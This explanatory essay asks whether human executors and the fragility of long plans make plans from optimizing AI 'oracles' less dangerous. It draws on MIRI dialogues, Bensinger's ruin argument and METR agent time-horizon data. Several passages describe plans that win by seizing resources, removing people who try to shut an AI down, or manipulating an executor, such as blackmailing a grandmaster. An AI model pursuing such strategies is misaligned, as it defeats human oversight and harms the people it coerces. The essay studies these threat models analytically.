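# Do human execution and the fragility of long plans reduce the danger of optimized plans?

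## The claim that plans themselves are dangerous, and the two doubts about it

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that act in the world by sending messages, moving money or running laboratory equipment. One proposal for making a very capable system safer is to have it only answer questions or write plans, and let people decide what to do with them. AI safety researchers call such a system an oracle. Some of them argue that this restriction adds far less safety than it appears to, because a plan that a powerful search has selected for success is dangerous whoever carries it out. Sceptics answer that long plans tend to fail in practice, and that the people asked to carry them out can change them or refuse.

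Suppose a family wants its furniture moved to a new flat, two hundred miles away, by Sunday evening. A *plan* is a sequence of actions for bringing about a stated outcome, possibly with branches for different events. The plan for this move might be to load the van on Friday and drive on Saturday, taking the coast road if the motorway closes. The *planner* is the system that searches for the plan and writes it down, here the removal firm's scheduling software. The *executor* is the person, organisation or machine that carries the plan out, here a driver and two porters. An *optimized plan* is one selected from many candidates because it scores highest on some measure of predicted success. The software would produce one if it generated ten thousand schedules, estimated for each the chance that the furniture arrives by Sunday evening, and printed the schedule with the highest estimate.

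The score in this example covers only arrival by Sunday. The highest-scoring schedule might leave the van blocking a neighbour's drive all night, or might have the porters tell the landlord about the move only once the van is outside, when it is too late for him to object. The search penalizes neither step, and the second makes arrival by Sunday more likely.

### Three versions of the claim

In a long written dialogue in September 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether plans themselves are dangerous. Ngo, an AI researcher, was the more optimistic of the two. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned for many years that advanced AI could kill everyone. Ngo asked whether one could build a system that makes much better plans than any human but doesn't pursue goals. He imagined a system that doesn't carry out its plans but "just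 writes them down for humans to look at".

Yudkowsky replied by asking what criterion the system uses to select the plans that people see, and why it should matter that the output passes through "the causal systems called humans" before reaching other causal systems, such as protein synthesizers or the Internet. If a superintelligence designs nanomachines, he said, it makes no obvious difference to safety whether it sends the DNA strings straight to a laboratory or people read them and retype them into an email.

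That example shows that involving a human doesn't automatically make a plan safer. But the humans in it exercise no judgement, because someone who retypes a DNA sequence they can't interpret is only passing on data. The example doesn't show how much safer a plan becomes when the human understands it and might refuse to carry it out.

Ngo guessed that the real objection was that a system trained on people's ratings of its plans will learn to produce plans that get good ratings, which may be bad plans. Yudkowsky accepted that as one version of the problem but set it aside. Even if the designers get exactly what they asked for, he replied, the system still outputs plans whose results score high on some function when humans follow them. He located the danger in what the plan has to accomplish, whatever sort of system produces it, and suggested picturing a time machine in place of a mind. The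 whole dispute depends on the condition that humans follow the plans.

Nate Soares, a MIRI colleague of Yudkowsky's who was moderating, predicted that some readers would protest that a planner only describes plans that would work if executed, while the frightening kind of AI executes them. Yudkowsky agreed that this is a real difference, but replied that the planner is "only one line of outer shell command away" from the frightening kind, meaning that anyone could connect its output to something that acts. When Ngo suggested a system that gives only a short, high-level description of a plan, Yudkowsky offered a perfectly safe but useless example, a one-line program that prints an instruction telling Ngo to save the world. If people could fill in the rest themselves, they would have done it already, so a useful plan has to contain the part that was hard to find.

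In his preface to the published dialogue, Yudkowsky asked that nobody summarise any one of these replies as his main argument, since he picks his replies to suit the other person's doubts, in this case Ngo's. His wider case for pessimism doesn't depend on these replies.

The second version comes from John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, in a conversation that Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, retold in partly fictional form as *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* Wentworth claims that if every possible plan for curing cancer were ranked by how likely it is to work, most of the plans near the top would involve acquiring resources, and most of those would do so in ways hostile to human values. This is because "acquire resources" takes little information to specify, whereas human values take a great deal, so a plan that gets the first right will usually get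 the second wrong. The argument concerns only a ranked list of plans and doesn't assume that anyone wants anything. Someone might then ask an oracle, trained to be honest and easy to interpret, for a plan from that list.

Raemon raises the obvious objection that a careful researcher will inspect the plans and discard the unfriendly ones, then asks whether the researcher can tell which ones are unfriendly. Wentworth adds that the space of plans is exponentially large, and that most plans in it don't work and most of those that do are bad, so people are wrong to imagine that they could ask for a hundred plans and find half of them reasonable.

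In the comments, Ngo asked what curing cancer has to do with the argument. He pointed out that its structure stays the same if "cure cancer" is replaced with "win a chess game against a grandmaster", yet people have built chess programs that beat every grandmaster and do nothing harmful. He was willing to grant the conclusion if the goal was "take over the galaxy". The argument must start to work at some level of difficulty between those two goals, and the dialogue doesn't establish that curing cancer is above that level. Other commenters answered that chess is isolated from the rest of the world, while medicine and business are not. That seems right, but nobody gave a precise answer when Ngo asked why the line falls at this level of difficulty and not at half or ten times as much.

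Rob Bensinger gives the most exact version, in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). Take all the plans that anyone could write down in some formal language, weight them by length, and draw one at random. All you know about it is that executing it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal. His example is fast whole-brain emulation, that is, a computer simulation of a human brain that runs faster than the original. Then, he claims, hitting a button to execute the plan would kill everyone, with very high probability. He gives three reasons:

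- Succeeding at something so hard usually requires knowledge and capabilities that suffice for many other dangerous things.
- A plan is likelier to succeed if it also gathers resources and eliminates threats.
- Human beings are both resources and potential threats.

He says this of the vast majority of such plans, and he concedes in a footnote that randomly drawn plans are a poor approximation of what machine learning produces.

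Among plans that succeed, a given plan's share is proportional to w × s, where w is the weight it gets from its length and s is its chance of succeeding if executed. Extra steps for seizing resources make a plan longer, which lowers w if the weighting favours short plans, as weightings usually do. For the claim to hold, plans with such steps must still dominate, either because the steps raise s enough or because the plans come in so many variants that their number makes up for their length. Neither is plausible for a house move, since short harmless plans routinely succeed. For whole-brain emulation, Bensinger assumes that short harmless plans almost never succeed. He may be right, but that is an assumption about how hard the task is, the issue Ngo's chess question had already raised.

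### What the button does

Bensinger's claim carries two conditions. The plan is known to succeed if someone executes it, and someone presses a button that executes it.

The argument relies heavily on the stipulations that the plan is guaranteed to succeed and that pushing a button carries it out. Real planners can only predict success, and human executors, unlike a button, can misread a step, run out of money or change their minds. Bensinger states these conditions openly because he wants to show that the danger doesn't depend on some murky property of "agents", and they are fine for that purpose. But even if every step of the argument is sound, it establishes only how bad things would be if a successful plan were carried out to the end. The two doubts are about whether a plan would be completed.

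The first doubt is that long plans are fragile. No planner can foresee everything, and each step is another chance for something to go wrong. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman make the difficulty of prediction one of their points in the essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. People who accept the claim about plans agree with much of this. Soares, in his summary of the dialogue, allows that a supposedly brilliant plan may not work, and gives the example of a plan for a Silicon Valley startup that would fail in practice. Bensinger's MIRI essay says that plans systematically take longer and hit more snags than people expect. He applies this to humanity's efforts to make AI safe and draws a pessimistic conclusion, but sceptics find the same observation hopeful because they apply it to the AI's plan.

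Soares went further in a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* Reality is too large and chaotic, he wrote, for anyone to set out a full plan in advance. Even a chess oracle can't list at the start of the game every move to play, because the tree of possible replies is too big. Asked for a plan to do something really hard, an oracle can therefore give one of four answers:

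- It has found no plan.
- It has run out of memory or time.
- Here is a plan, and one of its steps is to run a reasoning system that will work out the rest as events unfold.
- Keep feeding in observations, and the oracle will return one small action at a time, which by default nobody will understand.

The first two answers are harmless but useless. In the third case the safety problem moves to the reasoning system, and in the fourth the "oracle" is effectively steering events. So Soares accepts that long fixed plans fail, and concludes that anything that works will not be a long fixed plan. He makes an exception for tasks that brute trial and error can solve, and thinks curing cancer might be one.

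The second doubt is that people filter the plans they are given. Ngo's planner writes for human readers, and Raemon's researcher intends to throw the bad plans away. Human executors can reject a plan outright, refuse a step partway through, or quietly substitute something milder. In the house move example, the porters may refuse to ambush the landlord, and one of them may call to warn him.

The two doubts are distinct, though both could be described as "it wouldn't work in practice". The first is that unforeseen events may disrupt the plan, and the second is that whoever executes it may make mistakes or refuse to follow it. A flawless and obedient robot would remove the second doubt, but a motorway closure could still disrupt its plan. The first doubt mostly disappears on a chessboard, where nothing unforeseen can happen, but a human player can still refuse to make the planned move.

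Fragility and human judgement also differ in what they remove. Fragility removes a plan's benefits at the same rate as its harms, just as a burst tyre stops a van full of furniture as often as a van full of stolen goods. A planner whose plans break most of the time is therefore safer mainly because it is less useful. Judgement is selective when it works, since people can strike out the ambush and keep the coast road. That makes it a much more valuable protection than fragility, but it depends on people noticing what is wrong. Incompetence falls between the two. A porter who misreads the schedule is one of the people carrying out the plan, but his mistakes affect good and bad steps alike.

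### The reply that working plans protect their own execution

Those who think plans are dangerous have a reply to both doubts. If a search selects plans for success, it selects for whatever makes success more likely, including precautions against breakdowns and against people. In Soares's startup example, a plan that succeeds virtually every time anyone executes it, whatever obstacles come up, must contain ways of identifying obstacles and responding to them, such as methods for analysing competitors and pressing on their weak points. Plans that work across many circumstances contain mechanisms for correcting course, he argues, and this holds whatever the plan is aimed at. He compares such a plan to a laser that has to hit a small, distant target, which needs some means of refocusing in fog and of redirecting the beam when it meets a mirror. On this view, people who try to shut an AI down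 or change its aim are also obstacles to hitting the target, and it is odd to ask for a plan that overcomes every kind of interference except deliberate human interference.

Soares extends the point to arrangements in which people stay involved throughout. He says that an AI and a group of humans who replan together as events unfold still count as a plan in his sense, insofar as the arrangement works.

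One commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* applied this to the person executing the plan, using Ngo's chess example. An oracle looking for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster must account for the chance that the player has a heart attack, gets arrogant or misplays a perfect line. The best-scoring advice might therefore be to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster would realise that his opponent knows about his affair and lose deliberately, so the plan would work even if the player's chess was poor. Ngo replied that such a plan may well do better, but that a system can do the task very well without it, so selecting systems that do the task very well needn't produce ones that scheme.

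Ngo's answer identifies the weakness in the reply, which is also conditional. The reply describes plans that work, or that a search has pushed very hard towards working. It doesn't establish that any actual planner searches that hard, or that the planner's scoring accounts for real people who might refuse. In the house move, if the software assumes every porter does as he is told, adding a bonus for the porters won't improve a plan's score. Software with records of porters walking out of past moves might well include a bonus, and might also learn to keep information from the landlord.

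### Expected harm in four quantities

The disagreement is easier to follow with the quantities written out. For a single plan:

**expected harm = P(adopted) × [carry-through × harm if completed + (1 − carry-through) × harm if left unfinished]**

P(adopted) is the probability that someone with the means to start the plan decides to start it. *Carry-through* is the probability that an adopted plan is completed, meaning that the executor does the last step, whether or not the plan achieves its aim. Harm if completed is therefore an average over cases where the plan works and cases where it doesn't.

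Bensinger's button sets P(adopted) and carry-through to 1, and he stipulates that the finished plan succeeds, so his argument is only about the harm a completed plan does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this harm is 100 units, and that people adopt the plan half the time and finish it one time in five once they adopt it. If an abandoned plan does no damage, expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10, a tenth of the harm with the button. If an abandoned plan does 30 units of damage, expected harm is 0.5 × (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 30) = 22, and even a carry-through of zero would leave 15. Low carry-through can't bring expected harm below P(adopted) times the harm of an unfinished plan, and it raises expected harm where stopping halfway is worse than finishing, as when a family abandons a move on Saturday night with the old lease ended and the furniture in a lay-by.

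The arguments on each side move different parts of the formula:

| Argument | What it moves | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Small failures accumulate over many steps | Carry-through | Down |
| Retries and feedback let executors correct errors | Carry-through | Up |
| Prediction has limits, and the top-scoring plan tends to turn out worse than its estimate | Carry-through; harm if completed, where the harm depends on the plan working | Down |
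| The planner scores plans by what real people will do with them | P(adopted) and carry-through | Up |
| The plan includes steps that win cooperation or remove chances to intervene | P(adopted) and carry-through, and often both harm terms | Up |
| Executors misunderstand, or lack skill or resources | Carry-through and harm if completed | Mostly down, though a botched step can do harm of its own |
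| Executors refuse or alter harmful steps | P(adopted), carry-through and harm if completed | Down |
| Abandoned plans leave damage behind | Harm if left unfinished | Up |
| Someone tries again | The number of times the whole formula applies | Up |

The formula is exact for one plan but can be wrong when applied to averages over many plans. Suppose one plan does 100 units of harm and another does none, and people adopt half of the plans they receive and always finish them. Multiplying the averages gives 0.5 × 50 = 25 units per plan. The true figure is 0 if people reliably pick the harmless plan, and 50 if they pick the harmful one because it is more persuasive.

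## How failures add up over many steps, and what retries and feedback change

The simplest argument that long plans are fragile comes from multiplying the probabilities that each step succeeds. Suppose a plan has n steps and fails if any one of them fails, and each step succeeds with probability p regardless of how the others went. The whole plan then succeeds with probability pⁿ. If each step works 98% of the time, a fifty-step plan succeeds 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). At 90% per step, it succeeds about 0.5% of the time.

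Small changes in p greatly change a long plan's chance of success. The same fifty steps succeed 61% of the time when each step is 99% reliable, and 95% of the time at 99.9%. The chance of success falls to 50% after ln 0.5 / ln p steps, which is about 34 steps at 98%, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Anyone who argues that fragility makes plans less dangerous therefore needs an estimate of how reliable the steps are, and some reason to think they won't get more reliable.

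Retries matter even more. If the executor notices every failed step and tries it once more, with the same 98% chance of success, a step fails for good only when both attempts fail. That happens 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the time, so the plan succeeds 0.9996⁵⁰ = 98% of the time. The retries take little extra work, since fifty steps with a 2% failure rate produce one failure on average and so need about one extra attempt.

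That calculation treats every failure as bad luck that a retry might fix, like a flooded engine in a van. But some failures have lasting causes, such as a van having no engine at all. If half of all failures are like this, about 1% of steps fail however often the executor repeats them, and the plan's chance of success with one retry per step is only 60%. Unlimited retries would add less than one percentage point, so the share of failures with lasting causes matters much more than the number of retries. Some of those causes are events that nobody could have predicted, and others are people who refuse.

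The formula also assumes that steps fail independently, which they often don't. Suppose one removal crew in fifty botches every step and the other forty-nine never make a mistake. On average, 98% of steps still succeed, but so do 98% of plans, because all the failures fall on the same crew.

A per-step success rate is meaningful only for steps of a particular size, and it also isn't obvious what counts as a step. A two-hundred-mile drive could be one step or two hundred. At 98% per step, the chance of arriving is 98% if the drive is one step and about 2% if it is two hundred.

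### Seventy agreements in Oakland

Political scientists argued about this formula in the 1970s and 1980s. In *Implementation* (1984, first published in 1973), Pressman and Wildavsky followed a federal programme to create jobs for unemployed minority residents of Oakland, California. They counted seventy separate agreements that the programme needed from the people and agencies involved. If each agreement has a 95% chance, the chance of getting all seventy is 3%. At 99% each, it is 49%.

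Yet some federal programmes do work, which the formula makes hard to explain. In *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, Bowen (1982) accepted that probability theory applies but pointed out that multiplication is only one part of it. She added the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, and the way one agreement can change the odds of the next. With those included, success looks much more likely, and four ordinary tactics make sense. To see their effects, consider a more pessimistic, hypothetical case in which each of the seventy agreements has only an 80% chance. If the programme's managers ask each party once, everyone agrees about one time in six million.

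- Persistence: if the managers ask each party up to three times, and each request is a fresh chance, each agreement becomes 99.2% likely and all seventy together 57% likely.
- Packaging: if they bundle the seventy agreements into ten packages, each with an 80% chance, the total is 11%. Asking twice for each package raises it to 66%.
- Bandwagons: if every agreement cuts the next party's chance of refusing by a fifth, the total is about 35%, and adding more parties barely lowers it.
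- Policy reduction: the managers drop the parts of the programme that attract opposition, so that they need fewer agreements. What they then complete is a smaller programme.

Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, re-examined the original model and concluded that its "proof" depends on its assumptions and computations, and that its probability estimates have no empirical basis. The 80% used here has no empirical basis either, so neither 3% nor 57% is an estimate of how often programmes succeed. Bowen's point holds even without a correct estimate, because competent managers don't behave like the ones the multiplication describes, who approach each party separately, ask once and give up at the first refusal.

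Her tactics have limits. Asking three times helps only if the answer can change, and an official whose statute forbids the payment will refuse every time. Policy reduction also means that resistance may not make a dangerous plan safer. Dropping the parts people object to makes the plan safer and more likely to finish if those parts are the harmful ones, but if people object to something else, such as the cost, the harmful part may be what gets finished.

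### Plans that respond to events

An *open-loop* plan fixes its steps in advance, whatever happens along the way: leave at nine, take the motorway, unload at one. In a *closed-loop* plan, later steps depend on what the executor observes, so the executor can correct errors. Persisting after a refusal is a simple closed loop, since someone has to notice the refusal before asking again.

A plan with branches, like the one that keeps the coast road in reserve, is a *contingent plan*. Branches multiply quickly, since ten events that may or may not happen allow 1,024 combinations and fifty allow more than a quadrillion. Many combinations need the same response, so a planner can merge most of them, but the plan still covers only events the planner thought of. A short rule such as "take whichever open road is quickest" also covers closures that nobody listed, but it works only if somebody in the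 van can find out which roads are open.

This growth in branches is the problem with Soares's chess oracle, but it matters much less when someone can look at the board and apply a rule.

Figures on large human projects support this. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies why big projects go wrong, and the journalist Dan Gardner, draws on a database of more than 16,000 projects. Just under half came in on budget, 8.5% met both budget and schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits.

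The 0.5% figure is a very low base rate for plans going as written, but it would be far too low as an estimate of how often plans are carried out to the end, which requires only that somebody does the last step. The Sydney Opera House still opened, though ten years late and at more than fourteen times its original budget. The figures mostly show that people predict large projects poorly and then adapt as they go. They would count directly against a dangerous plan's success only if its harm depended on keeping to schedule, for instance if it had to finish before anyone found out about it.

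A retry is only possible if somebody or something detects the failure, though, and detection is imperfect. In the fifty-step example with one retry, an executor who notices only four failures in five completes the plan 81% of the time, compared with 98% for one who notices them all. Feedback also takes time, which a plan with a deadline may not have. And some steps allow no second attempt because the first failure does damage that can't be undone, as when a porter drops a piano down the stairs.

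Feedback can also give someone a chance to stop the plan. If a person checks progress after each of the fifty steps and has a 1% chance each time of calling it off, the plan gets through all fifty checks 61% of the time. Combined with the 98% chance of success with retries, that gives the plan a 59% chance of finishing. So human checks that fix nearly all the accidental failures could still leave a substantial chance that the plan never finishes.

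How much protection this gives depends on who does the checking. A lane-keeping system corrects the van's steering without giving anyone a decision to make. When people carry out a plan, they usually do the checking too, so they almost inevitably learn something about how the plan is going. But they may see only their own step. A porter who knows that the sofa is in the van may not know what the landlord has been told.

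### Failure rates of AI agents

Most measurements of how success falls as tasks get longer come from AI agents, which are language models that use tools to work through a task over many steps. These agents carry out the tasks themselves, so the results bear most directly on plans that AI systems carry out. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, summarises an agent's ability as a *time horizon*. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds four times in five. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to do it, and the agent is typically several times faster.

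Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human task time. This avoids the need to count steps, because six ten-minute tasks in a row are as risky as one sixty-minute task. It also makes the 50% horizon a half-life, so an agent that succeeds half the time on a one-day task succeeds a quarter of the time on a two-day task. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it. Ord took the model's fit to METR's data as a hint that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

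A constant failure rate fit even the original data only roughly. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues at METR found that the task length at which AI models succeed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the length at which they succeed 50% of the time. A constant rate implies it would be about three times shorter. Humans, by contrast, did better on long tasks than a constant rate implies. Ord noted that their success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half, which implies 6% at twelve hours, but it was still above 20%.

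The gap appears again with a newer model. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Ord's ratio then implies an 80% horizon of about 5.2 hours. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes, while the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives 4 hours. Both figures are below the prediction, and the true miss may be larger because 16 hours is a lower bound.

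That bound is at the limit of what METR's tasks could measure, and METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. As of January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026). So the comparison shows that the constant rate is off, but only roughly by how much.

Ord has since changed his mind. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a reanalysis of METR's data that uses a Weibull curve, a standard model in the statistics of survival. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is 0.5 raised to the power (t/T)ᵏ. With k = 1 the failure rate is constant, and with k below 1 it falls as tasks get longer. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. Here is what those values imply for two executors with the same 50%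 horizon:

| Task length | Constant rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |
| A hundred times the 50% horizon | effectively 0 | 0.002% | 2% |

For Mythos Preview, k = 0.6 implies an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours, somewhat below the measured value. The far ends of these curves are guesswork. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's type of curve does, and that the data don't show which is right. Still, the table counts against the argument that simply multiplying per-step success rates makes very long plans impossible. At ten times the 50% horizon, the human curve gives a success rate two hundred times higher than the constant rate does.

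### Whether a second attempt helps

The measured failure rate can fall as tasks get longer even if executors don't become more reliable as they go, so the data don't show that they do. Suppose every task has a constant failure rate, but some tasks are easy and others hard. At short lengths, successes come from both kinds, but at long lengths nearly all come from the easy kind, so the average failure rate seems to fall even though each task's rate stays the same.

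Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve of METR's type could come entirely from tasks with constant failure rates whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less. Both published values for Mythos Preview meet that condition. They are evidence against a single failure rate shared by all tasks, but each task could still have its own constant rate.

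Repeated runs of the same task are more informative, and they bear directly on the value of retries. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian analysed METR's runs more broadly in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). According to Zhao, they found that 83% of the sets of runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent.

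If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the mixed third of tasks, its overall success rate is 50%. Five attempts at each task would raise that to 97% if every attempt were independent. But because it always fails on another third of the tasks, five attempts raise it only to about 66%, and no number of attempts can raise it above two-thirds. On these assumptions, about two-thirds of its first-attempt failures have a lasting cause. Using that share in the fifty-step example gives 51%, compared with 60% for a share of one half. But these tasks are near the limit of the model's ability, and easier steps may fail for more accidental reasons.

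Zhao also used repeated runs to test whether the failure rate rises or falls within a task. For five frontier models in METR's older data, the test suggests that it rises, the opposite of what Ord inferred. The test relies on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, and on the newer task set the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao acknowledges that human time may just be a loose measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian offer some support for this, finding that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rises steadily outside that range.

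METR's repeated runs start from scratch, but in a second attempt within a single run, the executor can see the first failure and might learn from it or be thrown off by it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, in a setting close to the division between planner and executor. They gave language models the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so only execution could fail. The models became more likely to make mistakes when their own earlier errors were in the text they were working from. Using larger models did not reduce this effect, but letting models reason before answering did.

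Suppose, again with invented numbers, that after a step fails, the retry has a 20% chance of failing instead of 2%. The fifty-step plan then succeeds 82% of the time, down from 98% but still more than twice as often as with no retries. Sinha and colleagues also stress that small gains in accuracy per step allow far longer tasks. Their results are a reason to expect AI execution to become less fragile, and the rise in METR's time horizons, from about 2 hours for GPT-5 to at least 16 for Mythos Preview, fits that expectation.

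### Messier tasks, and tasks that a planner can choose

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a computer can check. Agents can most easily use feedback to correct their mistakes under those conditions, and Kwa and colleagues found that agents struggled when feedback was unclear or they had to seek out information. Both problems are more common in real work. Naam compares the benchmark with records of how AI companies use their own models, and finds that the models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks about nine minutes long at Google and sixteen minutes long at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for impossible assignments and faulty tools. He estimates that extrapolations from METR's benchmark overstate these lengths by factors of 41 and 33, respectively.

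That gap is evidence for the sceptics, though part of it comes from how METR measures human times. Its times come from skilled people who are new to the task, and someone who already knows the project may need far less time. In the other direction, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that counting failed human attempts would raise METR's horizons by 28 to 47%.

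The same company records also show that success falls slowly as tasks get longer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents succeeded without help on 46% of research tasks of two to four hours and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. These are OpenAI's figures about its own product. Under a constant failure rate, doubling the length squares the success rate, so 46% should have fallen to about 21%. Starting from Naam's sixteen minutes, a constant rate would give about 8% for a three-hour task. Agents fail on many short tasks and succeed on many long ones, which is the pattern to expect if some tasks are much easier for them than others.

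METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds new tasks, some of them much longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. An agent that can't tell a useful evaluation from a useless one also can't tell when it needs to try again, so retries help it less.

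These success rates are all averages over tasks that somebody else chose. A planner that searches for success can choose its own route to a goal, and it will favour routes whose steps are reliable and easy to check and repeat. If the tasks at the length where GPT-5 averages 50% success were all alternative routes to one goal, a planner that could tell in advance which third always worked would succeed every time. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would do no better than 50%. The protection that fragility gives against an optimized plan therefore depends on how well the planner can predict which plans will work.

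## Limits of prediction and the overrating of chosen plans

A planner can favour reliable plans only if it can tell which ones are reliable. Sceptics doubt that it can, partly because some of the world may be unpredictable to any planner, however intelligent, and partly because a planner that always takes its highest-scoring plan will tend to take one it has overrated.

### How far ahead intelligence helps

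Barak and Edelman argue that intelligence helps a planner less the further ahead it plans. Over a short horizon, a complex model can predict far better than a simple one. Both models' errors grow as the horizon lengthens, until the complex model does no better than a simple rule such as guessing the historical average. So AI should have a big advantage at work that people can judge on its own merits, such as designing a bridge, and a small one at setting the strategy of a company or a country over many years.

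Their main comparison is with the weather. Forecasts have improved a great deal over the decades, but accuracy still drops sharply with each extra day, and heavy computer simulation is most useful over a range of days to weeks. They think economic forecasting follows the same pattern. The weather shows that such a horizon exists in one well-studied system, but it doesn't show where the horizon lies for a company or a political campaign, and they describe the general curve in their essay as a cartoon. The comparison is also limited because forecasters can't change the weather, while a plan is meant to change what happens.

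AI Impacts, a research group, treats this as one version of a broader possibility, that people already do many important tasks nearly as well as they can be done. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the group, Heninger and Johnson (2023) explain why prediction might be limited. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely then extends useful forecasts by only ten days, and a million times more precisely by twenty. For the weather, they put the limit at about ten days, after which simulations did worse than historical climate data. Quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the atomic scale, so no amount of intelligence can remove the limit entirely.

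Heninger and Johnson draw only limited conclusions from this. Someone who can't say whether it will rain on 9 March next year can still say roughly how wet March will be, though in some chaotic systems even the averages shift unpredictably. They think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. But they say the underlying questions about the brain are partly unsolved.

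Barak and Edelman also argued that long-range planning is hard to train. If an AI earns a reward only at the end of a long sequence of actions, and any action might lead to a dead end, its chance of ever earning the reward falls exponentially with the length of the sequence. The chances of getting past each step multiply, as they do in the argument that a fifty-step plan is hopeless. They wrote in 2022, and AI agents can now do much longer tasks, but the 16 hours or more that METR reported for Mythos Preview is still far short of the years they had in mind.

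### The test scores of Swedish leaders

For evidence about people, Barak and Edelman use cognitive tests that the Swedish army gave to recruits. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues had compiled the scores by occupation. The scores below are in standard deviations above the average for all men tested.

| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
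| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Political scientists | 0.9 | 513 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

If quick information processing were the key to leadership, they say, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average. But people in the jobs they think need longer-range decisions score lower and often earn more. They concede that companies might do better with cleverer chief executives, but find it implausible that firms paying so much would keep failing to hire them.

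The table gives weaker support than this suggests. Among chief executives, scores rise steadily with firm size, and the heads of the largest firms score about the same as lawyers. If larger firms need longer-range decisions involving more people, that trend is evidence against the argument.

Selection for other traits would also pull the scores down. Suppose success as a chief executive depends on the total of sixteen independent, equally important traits, and boards pick the top one person in a thousand on that total. Those people would average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean on the total but only 0.84 on each trait, including intelligence, which is almost exactly what the heads of large Swedish firms score. Yet the returns to intelligence in this example don't diminish, because each extra standard deviation adds as much as the one before. The example partly supports the sceptics,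 since one standard deviation of intelligence moves the total by only a quarter of a standard deviation. So the Swedish data are decent evidence that leadership takes more than intelligence, but we can infer very little from them about what would happen far outside the range of human scores.

### Plans that don't need the forecast

A planner doesn't have to predict everything that will happen during its plan. The removal firm can't know whether the motorway will close on Saturday, but if the van leaves a day early, a closure won't stop the furniture arriving by Sunday evening. Commenters on Heninger and Johnson's essay made this point with pinball. Nobody can predict the ball's path beyond a few bounces, but expert players keep it in the parts of the table where they can control it. One commenter argued that someone with a well-behaved oracle would ask it for plans to solve problems rather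 than for predictions of unpredictable things, and that the oracle would offer plans that don't rely on such predictions.

This is a good reply where such plans exist. But the search can then choose only from plans that work across many possible futures, and for some goals there may not be any. A plan to win a particular election, for instance, may have to rely on guesses about how millions of people will react to events that haven't happened yet.

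Another commenter argued that chaotic systems are easy to steer, since a tiny, well-chosen push now can make a large difference later. Others replied that steering takes constant contact. Errors in the push also grow, so someone has to keep measuring and pushing again, and anyone nearby who reacts quickly can cancel the effect. One of them suggested that if chaos in a person's mind meant an AI had to keep intervening to stay in control, a nature retreat would be enough to break its influence. This especially limits written plans, because a document can't keep pushing. At most, it can include an instruction to come back for more advice, which makes it a closed-loop plan.

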